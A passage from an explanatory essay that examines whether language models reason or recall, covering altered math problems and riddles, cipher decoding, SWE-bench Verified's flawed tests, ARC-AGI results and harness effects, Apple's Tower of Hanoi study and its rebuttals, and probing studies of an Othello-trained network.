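Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasize how widely scores varied between versions, by more than 12% for one model and around 15% for another. It isn't clear how much this spread means. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such tests would typically be about 18 points apart. A solver with a reliable method would get a given template right every time or wrong every time, so its scores would not vary like that. But a solver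 with a good method who made careless slips would vary, so the spread can't show that a model has no method.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer. In one, a call from a phone booth costs $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after ten minutes, so an hour costs 6 + 25 = $31. If the price falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the hour costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. A 25% discount on bills over $10 then makes it $18. Accuracy fell as they added clauses, and the drop grew with each addition. They see this as a sign of pattern matching, but longer problems also give more chances for a mistake, and people find them harder too.

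Their most damaging test added a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185, as did the much smaller Llama3-8B. Accuracy on such problems fell by more than 65% for the worst-affected model and significantly even for o1-preview, an early version of the reasoning model o1. Showing models eight worked versions of the same problem without the extra clause didn't generally restore their accuracy.

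A defender could say that school problems normally include only the numbers needed to solve them. This is surely part of the cause, but it supports the critics' point, since it means the models were following the usual pattern of school problems instead of the story about the kiwis.

Arithmetic in an unusual number system is a similar test. Ananya describes researchers asking GPT-4 to add 27 and 62, first normally and then in base 9, which has no digit above 8. The usual sum is 89. In base 9, 7 + 2 is written as 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is also written as 10, so the answer is 100. GPT-4 did better than chance on such sums but far worse than on ordinary ones. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues got a starker result when they trained the older GPT-3 on most multiplication problems up to four digits by two. It became nearly perfect on those problems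 but did badly on the ones they had held back, and it sometimes reached a correct answer through wrong intermediate steps. The recall claim was therefore close to the truth for GPT-3 on long multiplication.

### Probable and improbable answers

The way models are trained can explain all of these failures. McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned in *Embers of autoregression* (2024) that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. ("Autoregression" is the technical name for next-token prediction.) They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 11 simple tasks.

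One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!", and moving each letter back 13 places decodes any message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and 13% when it was an improbable string of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

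McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. In choosing an output, a model in effect weighs how well each candidate fits the input against how probable the candidate is as text:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

(The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".) For a cipher, only one output fits, so P(input | output) should be zero for every other candidate and the second factor should be irrelevant. But a network's estimates for the other candidates are never exactly zero. In one of their examples, the coded sentence said that some names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's estimates of P(input | output) are 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 for "changed", but that "changed" is 50 times more probable in such a sentence. The weights are then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 50 = 5, and the model has about an 85%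 chance of writing the wrong word. If the estimates improved to 0.999 and 0.001, the weights would be 0.999 and 0.05, and the model would write the right word about 95% of the time.

How common the task was also mattered. Internet users often hide spoilers with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts, 1, 3 and 13, and less than 3% on all the other 22. It had therefore probably not learned to shift letters in general. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, so even then not every language model had this limitation.

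McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them. They mostly asked models for an immediate answer, and knew that letting a model work step by step could raise its accuracy considerably.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave o1-preview, a reasoning model, some of the tasks they had given GPT-4. Like GPT-4, it did better on more probable messages, decoding 92% of the most probable and 47% of the least probable. But it did nearly as well on the least probable messages as GPT-4 had done on probable ones. It also had little trouble with uncommon versions of tasks. It got 100% of acronyms right when they used the first letter of each word, and 99.9% when they used the second letter, which is rarer.

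Such high scores could hide a weakness, so the researchers made some tasks harder. They asked o1-preview to sort lists of words beginning with "i", and it did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also used more tokens before answering when the message was improbable, and far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones. The later model therefore had methods that worked on unfamiliar versions of the tasks, but it needed more steps to apply them and made more mistakes when the answer was unusual.

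### Riddles without a trick

By 2026, school sums and simple ciphers no longer challenged the best models, but altered riddles still did. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night, and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday.

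The researchers, all at Princeton, put each of the 60 questions to nine models ten times and had another model grade the answers. (A person graded a sample of 240 and mostly agreed with the model's grades.) They also gave 100 adults six questions each on paper. Models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people averaged 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. Over both kinds combined, people scored about 66% and models about 68%, so a single overall score would have hidden this difference.

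In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models gave a clever answer to a plain question. To test whether memorization caused this, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to supply the rest word for word.

| Model | Riddles recalled nearly verbatim | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
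| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is about the most direct evidence possible for the recall claim, because the same memory that helps with the original riddle hurts when the old answer no longer applies. Claude Opus 4.6, among the strongest models available at its release in February 2026, scored best on the original riddles and worst on the altered ones.

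But Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized just as many riddles and still answered 86% of the altered ones correctly (91% in a statistical estimate that allows for differences between riddles). A model can therefore memorize the famous answer without having to repeat it, so the other eight models' failures can't be due to something that all language models must do.

The comparison with people is also less fair than it looks. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. That makes sense for the real riddles, but it means that the people had no remembered answer to mislead them, while the models had many. A fairer comparison would use people who know these riddles by heart. Some of them would probably give the remembered answer, such as "the horse is called Sunday", before hearing the whole question.

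Some of the altered questions are also strange. Asking "How is that possible?" about a person who has ten peaches, loses three and has seven left suggests that something needs explaining. Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that a riddle's form is good statistical evidence of a trick, and reply that the models still failed to check whether the content called for a trick answer. Some people would probably make the same mistake, and about a fifth of the human answers to altered riddles were wrong.

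The most important limitation is that none of the models answered in a thinking mode, in which they work as reasoning models. The instructions also asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, so the experiment measured quick answers. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview on rare tasks suggests that many of these errors would disappear with more reasoning steps, but this experiment can't show how many.

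The "car wash" question, which went viral in 2026, raises the same issue. Someone needs to wash their car, and the car wash is 100 feet away. Should they walk or drive? Many chatbots recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. One gave the reason that starting and parking the car would take longer than the walk. Walking makes sense for nearly every other errand of that distance, which is presumably why the models recommended it.

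According to Chris Hay, an IBM scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the models that failed were typically smaller ones or ones with thinking switched off. He didn't name the models, and IBM sells AI products, so this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits the results with ciphers. His colleague Marina Danilevsky said the question no longer works because it has been on Reddit and the models have learned it. She said the same of another viral question, about a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom. Chatbots had said it was impossible to drink from the cup, which only needed turning over.

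If she is right, these questions were useful for perhaps a few months. A model's failure on them was evidence of a weakness, but later success is no evidence that the weakness has gone. Critics tend to forget this when they repeat old failures, as do enthusiasts when they announce that the new model passes. Researchers can avoid the problem by designing puzzles that have no precedent and keeping them private.

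### A compromised coding benchmark

Contamination matters more when the test is one that companies use to advertise their models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the project's code so that it passes a set of tests, so the benchmark is scored by outcome. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI released an audit and said the benchmark no longer had value as a measure of coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

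OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed to solve, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems (16.4% of the benchmark), had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

A test can reject a correct solution. Suppose a bug report describes a program that accepts negative ages, and two programmers fix it. One makes the program reply "Age must be positive", and the other "Invalid age". If the test requires the exact words "Invalid age", which the bug report never mentioned, the first programmer fails despite fixing the bug. A model that had memorized the project's original fix would produce the required words and pass.

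Each fault in the benchmark therefore makes the other worse. Suppose a model solves every problem correctly without remembering the original solutions, and the 82 flawed tests always reject its work. It would pass the other 418 problems and score 83.6%. To score 90%, it would have to pass 450 problems, including at least 32 with flawed tests. A model could pass some of those by luck, because a flawed test needn't reject every correct solution. But the further a score rises above the low eighties, the more likely it is that the model is reproducing details it couldn't have worked out from the problem, so near the top of the scale a higher score might even be a worse sign.

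Flawed tests can also make a model look less able than it is. A model that scores 75% may have correctly solved many of the problems it was marked as failing, so critics can't treat the missing 25% as a measure of what it can't do. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the remaining 362 problems, because OpenAI picked the 138 for being often failed, and unfair tests are more common among such problems. Models usually pass the other 362, so those tests probably don't reject much correct work, though they might accept some incorrect work.

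OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it isn't a neutral judge of it, but Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, also rated it "Flawed" on September 3, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). The finding that models had seen some of the problems doesn't show how many of their passes came from memory. Measuring that would take new problems of matched difficulty, as with GSM8K, and someone would also have to check the tests first.

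## Whether models solve puzzles unlike those they have seen

Newly written school math problems and altered riddles show how far a model depends on the specific questions it was trained on, but every large model has been trained on thousands of problems of both kinds. Skeptics also wanted to know how models handle new kinds of problems, and they relied mostly on two groups of tests. One is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. The other is a set of four old puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, which researchers at Apple made steadily longer until the models failed.

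### Inferring a rule from examples

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid, and get every cell right. The grids are up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell is one of ten colors. In the invented example below, which is simpler than most real puzzles, a dot is a black cell, # is green and o is yellow.

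```
First pair                     Second pair

. . . . .      . . . . .       # # # . .      # # # . .
. # # # .      . # # # .       # . # . .      # o # . .
. # . # .  ->  . # o # .       # # # . .  ->  # # # . .
. # # # .      . # # # .       . . # . #      . . # . #
. . . . .      . . . . .       . . # # #      . . # # #
```

Many rules fit the first pair. One is to turn the middle of the grid yellow, but in the second pair the middle cell is green and stays green. Another is to turn yellow any black cell that has green on its left and right, but in the second pair the cell inside the cup shape at the bottom right has green on both sides and stays black. A rule that fits both pairs is to turn yellow any black cell that green completely encloses. If the new grid contained a closed green loop around six black cells, and a second loop with a gap in one side, the solver should turn the six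 cells yellow and leave the second loop unchanged.

This takes almost no knowledge beyond what small children have, such as knowing that objects hold together and can have an inside. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that people need about 30 seconds on average to solve one of the original puzzles. Chollet and Mike Knoop set up the foundation to run contests on the puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the solutions to others should help little.

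### Chollet's argument and his prediction

Chollet built the puzzles around a distinction between skill and intelligence. In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill at a known task is a poor guide to intelligence, because a developer can nearly always raise it with more practice data. For example, a chess program may beat every living player but be unable to learn checkers.

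In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet applied the distinction to language models. He described them as databases that can fill in the gaps between stored examples. He accepted that such a system might automate many jobs, but argued that it would fail when the world changed in ways its data didn't cover. He doubted that developers could solve ARC just by making language models larger, though he agreed this was an empirical question. He said he would need to see a model adapt on the spot to something absent from its training data before changing his mind.

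Patel objected that Chollet was calling something memorization in a machine that he would call skill in a person. He suggested that creativity itself might be filling gaps between many patterns. Chollet could reply that if models generalized as well as their defenders thought, they should easily solve ARC puzzles, which take a person half a minute. In early 2024 models did badly on them, so this was a good reply at the time, but it committed Chollet to taking success on ARC seriously if it came.

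### The first two versions

The first ARC contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, reports little improvement before 2024. In that year's contest, which drew 1,430 teams, the best entries used test-time training, in which a program adjusts its network to each puzzle's examples before answering. The foundation reports a best score of 53.5%, while the survey lists 55.5% for a team called MindsAI.

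Then OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did well, and in December 2024 Chollet himself announced o3's result and called it a breakthrough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.5% on this first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026).

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but harder rules, often with several steps. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure people could solve all of them, and their average time rose to about 300 seconds. A team from Nvidia won that year's contest with 24%, using a fairly small model with 4 billion parameters. The contests limit computing power, so winning scores can be well below what the largest commercial models achieve.

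Chollet's prediction was right about the systems he had described. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which he co-wrote, models with pretraining alone still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But the systems that succeeded were also language models, with a further stage of training and more tokens to work with. After that, ARC results no longer supported the claim that language models could only rearrange familiar text, and the paper credits reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems that are new to them.

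The paper then qualifies this, arguing that reasoning models work only in areas where the underlying model has enough knowledge and a program can check the answers. It also claims that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in this way, which seems too generous to people, since somebody who has never studied chemistry can't reason very far about a reaction.

Its other, more serious qualification is that developers may have trained their models for the test. A model can invent puzzles in the style of ARC, attempt them, check its solutions with a program, and train on the successful attempts. After millions of attempts, the model may have trained on something very similar to a private puzzle, even though nobody leaked it. The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, perhaps unintentionally. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of bare numbers,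 referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are ARC's color codes, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colors. This shows that the model recognized the format, but it's weak evidence of heavy practice, because anyone can download the public puzzles, and a model could learn the codes from reading about them.

### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to make practice less useful. It has 135 small games, 110 of them private, played on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colors. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. Each game's first level is easy enough to teach the basic idea, and later levels combine it with others. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and designed the private games to be unlike the public ones.

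The score rewards learning quickly. For each level, the foundation compares the number of actions that a program took, a, with a baseline from people playing for the first time, h:

level score = (h / a)²

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a program that takes 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, up to a cap. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

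Very low scores under this formula are easy to misread. If a program finishes only the first of five levels in every game and takes four times as many actions as the baseline, it earns 1/16 of 1/15, or about 0.4%, despite completing a fifth of the levels. The best score at release was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. This was a bad result, but it doesn't mean the model could solve one game in 200.

The statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that an average person can solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it, though for many games the number was much higher. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

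Scores rose quickly over the next six months. The table gives results on 55 of the private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | ARC Prize's own | 0.20% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ARC Prize's own | 0.40% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's own | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's own | 7.8% |
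| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's own | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's own (Standard) | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

### Why one model has two scores

A harness is the software that controls what a model can see, remember and do during a test. ARC Prize uses the same Standard harness for every company's models. It carries forward the notes a model writes in its replies, but not the private reasoning that came before them. OpenAI complained in July that this meant GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh after every action. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

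OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. With these settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote a sixth as many tokens. The Provider Adapter harness that ARC Prize used for Astra makes the same two changes.

The effect on Astra was even larger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did better with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at the low setting (17.5%). This may be because a model that reasons privately writes less in the notes that are kept, but that is a guess.

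ARC Prize had good reason to want a plain, common harness, because people can build their own intelligence into the software. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without help and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed using a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without that harness. The high score evidently depended on help that suited some games but not others.

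The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no strategy for the games, and any developer can use its features for other work. People in the foundation's tests could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so in this respect the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The benchmark supports comparing Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous gain.

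With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after programs learned to finish the games. Astra's notes may show part of how it did this. For each game, it invented a shorthand to record the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the next few moves. These notes may not correspond to anything inside the network, but a player who was only pressing keys in familiar patterns would have little use for them.

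The runs cost much more per game than human players did. The 55 games cost $26,098 (about $475 per game) with the Standard harness and $18,817 (about $342 per game) in the best run with the adapter. The foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the foundation as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But the foundation declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, the same action always has the same effect, and everything happens on a small grid, which is true of very little outside games. Knoop wrote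 that there was not enough evidence to call the result AGI "yet".

The foundation published its reservation before anyone had come close, so it didn't change its standard after the fact. But Astra may have practised on similar games. OpenAI could have generated thousands of them from the 25 public examples, and outsiders can't easily check whether it did. Even so, Astra would still have had to discover the rules of each private game, and the human testers had presumably played games before too. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that models fail whenever they haven't seen a problem, but weaker evidence about how efficiently Astra would learn something unlike anything in its training.

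### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues) appeared in June 2025, when reasoning models were less than a year old. It used puzzles whose length the researchers could control. Its title is very close to the card-trick objection, and it drew perhaps more attention than any other skeptical result. Several of the researchers had also worked on the altered school sums.

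In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another using a third, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a line have to swap places without moving backwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks in a given order.

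The researchers mainly compared models with and without reasoning, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

Shojaee and colleagues found that on the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, reasoning helped. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, both kinds scored almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to use fewer tokens, although they had plenty left. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize, and that their way of reasoning might face a fundamental barrier.

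In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus said the result confirmed his claim since 1998 that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data and break down outside it. He noted that Claude solved seven discs less than 80% of the time and almost never solved eight. The economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with a program in 1957, and students write such programs in their first semester. Marcus conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight discs, but he answered that we build computers to do long and tedious calculations without mistakes, so a machine that fails in the same way as a person is no advance.

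That is a fair demand to make of a product, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the models' reasoning is an illusion. We don't conclude that a person who makes a mistake at move 90 was only pretending to think.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) wrote the most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. One complaint was that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens and 13 discs need about 82,000, which is more than the 64,000 the Claude and DeepSeek models could write. Models sometimes stopped earlier, explaining that the pattern continued and that they were keeping the answer from getting too long.

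Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The Apple team had marked models as failing those puzzles.

Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though the trials were too few to give a reliable success rate.

Lawsen had meant the reply as an obvious joke, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him admitting that it had been taken for real research. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called it an "error-ridden joke" and treated it as refuted. The reply did contain mathematical mistakes, which Lawsen later corrected, but its point about the boat was right. Shojaee and colleagues removed the crossings with six or more pairs and the towers of more than 12 discs from a revised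 version of their paper.

The complaint about length is weaker. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus observed that models failed at eight discs, which need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. In a later version, Lawsen accepts that the failures come well before the limit and suggests that models end their answers early rather than running out of room. That could explain incomplete answers but not wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50.

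Marcus replied that the programs are symbolic code, so their success supports his long-standing view that AI should combine neural networks with symbolic methods. He compared the test to a math exam, where the teacher wants to know whether the student understands integration and doesn't care that software can do it. The models may also have recalled the program, which is in many textbooks. This is a good objection to using the Tower of Hanoi as evidence of understanding. But if the models already know the method, the puzzle is also a poor way to show that they fail on unfamiliar problems, because the difficulty lies in carrying out the method over many steps.

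### A small error rate over many moves

To move n discs, a player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

One disc takes 1 move, so two take 3, three take 7, and in general n discs take 2ⁿ − 1. The researchers counted an attempt as correct only if every move was legal and the discs ended up in the right place. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and never recovers from a mistake, then it succeeds with probability

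P(n) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will therefore almost always solve the puzzle with five discs and almost always fail with twelve, even though it is as accurate on the last move as on the first. A small, constant error rate can cause a sharp collapse without any point at which reasoning stops working. Cutting the error rate from one in 1,000 moves to one in 10,000 would raise the success rate at twelve discs from 2% to 66%.

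The Apple team tested a related explanation, that the random draw of tokens gives a long answer many chances to go wrong. They ran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness, and its accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but not ordinary slips, which a model can make without randomness.

A constant error rate still doesn't fit all of the results. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so at a constant error rate it should roughly square the success rate. R1 solved eight discs 18.2% of the time, so it should have solved nine about 3% of the time, or less than once in 25 attempts, and it solved none. But if Claude solved seven discs nearly 80% of the time, it should have solved eight about 64% of the time, and it almost never did. Claude also got through more than 100 moves correctly with 10 discs but made its first mistake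 before move 50 with 12, so its error rate apparently rose with the size of the puzzle, even for moves near the beginning.

This explanation works even less well for the shorter puzzles. River Crossing with three pairs takes 11 moves, so a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve it 99% of the time. Models mostly failed, and their first mistake came as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of larger crossings, in which case the failures would fit the recall claim. The rule about agents may also be hard to keep track of, since a single crossing can break it on either bank or in the boat.

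Marcus and the Apple researchers most emphasize the finding that giving models the algorithm didn't help. Mirzadeh told Marcus that the model then only had to follow the steps, and that its process was therefore "not logical and intelligent". The result is less surprising for the Tower of Hanoi. If a model already has the method and fails through slips in carrying it out, giving it the method again won't reduce the slips. Why the model slips at all with the procedure in front of it, and why it slips earlier on larger puzzles, remain unexplained.

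Shojaee and colleagues anticipated part of this reply and repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less famous puzzle. Again, supplying the algorithm made no difference. But that algorithm is a search that tries each possible move in turn and goes back when it gets stuck, so a model that followed it faithfully would have to explore many dead ends and keep track of where it was. A direct procedure for producing the shortest solution would have been a better test, because following a fixed list of steps is much less work.

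If slips are the problem, checking should help. Suppose a system makes three independent attempts at each move and takes the majority answer. If each attempt is 99.9% accurate, the majority is wrong only about three times in a million. The chance of solving 12 discs rises from 2% to about 99%, and the chance of solving 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves, is still about 91%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model that misunderstands the position once will probably misunderstand it again. Voting also wouldn't help with River Crossing if the model had the rule wrong.

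Readers soon reported in the comments on Marcus's article that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved the puzzle with eight discs and that another model had solved it with nine. These are single attempts, and Marcus had already allowed that bigger models might do better. He worried that nobody could know in advance which puzzles, at which sizes, a model would fail to solve. That is a real problem for anyone who wants to rely on a model, and it applies equally to Astra. But it differs from the complaint in the paper's title, because a system can fail unpredictably and still be reasoning when it succeeds.

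## What has been found inside the models

Marcus and the Apple researchers judged models' reasoning by the moves the models wrote down, but the no-model claim is about what happens before a model writes anything. The claim is that nothing in the system represents what the words are about. Researchers can test this more directly in a network than in a person, because whoever runs a network can read every number it computes, change any of them, and run it again. But the numbers are hard to interpret, because there are a great many of them and none is labeled.

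### Probes and interventions

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some feature of the subject matter from the activations. For the story about Ana's keys, they would collect activations from thousands of similar stories, label each with the place where the keys are, train the probe on most of them, and test it on the rest. The simplest kind of probe multiplies the activations, x, by a table of weights, W, and converts the results into probabilities:

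p = softmax(Wx)

(Softmax is a function that turns any list of numbers into positive ones that add up to 1.)

An accurate probe proves little about what the network itself computes or uses. The activations contain at least some record of the words in the text, so a powerful probe might infer where the keys are from that record even if the network never did. A probe may also detect information that the network carries but doesn't use.

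Researchers therefore intervene, for example by replacing the pattern for "coat" with the one for "drawer", and watch the output. If the answer changes to match, the pattern affects it. This doesn't show that the model always reaches its answer that way, or that the pattern has no other effects.

### A network trained on Othello moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used both methods on a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change color. The researchers trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games made of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as C5, with no board, colors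 or rules.

Such a list leaves out most of what determines whether a move is legal. If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 turns black. But D5 never appears in the list, because the four central squares are full from the start. A network needs the discs' current colors, or some substitute for them, to pick out legal moves.

Othello-GPT's top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorization, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so it couldn't have been repeating memorized games.

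The simplest probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe, with two layers, got only 1.7% wrong at best. On an untrained network with random parameters, the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong, while guessing "empty" every time would have got 47% wrong. Even a random network therefore preserves a good deal of information about the board, and training accounts for the improvement from 26% to 1.7%.

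For the intervention, the researchers picked one disc and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that disc changed to a different color. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Counting both missed and illegal moves, the predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. When the researchers edited boards into positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is more persuasive because the network can't have memorized which moves follow a position that never occurs.

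Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then showed that the simple probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong feature. The network doesn't record discs as black or white but as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. When they trained simple probes on that distinction, accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Editing the board became equally simple. If d is the direction in the activations that stands for "mine" on a given square, and α is a number that sets the strength of the edit, then

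x′ = x + αd

With this addition, the errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. This result removes most of the worry that the probe was working out the board itself, since the probe is a weighted sum, which is much too simple to apply the rules of Othello. It also shows that researchers who fail to find a representation may just have looked for it in the wrong form.

The evidence for a learned board comes from more than one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

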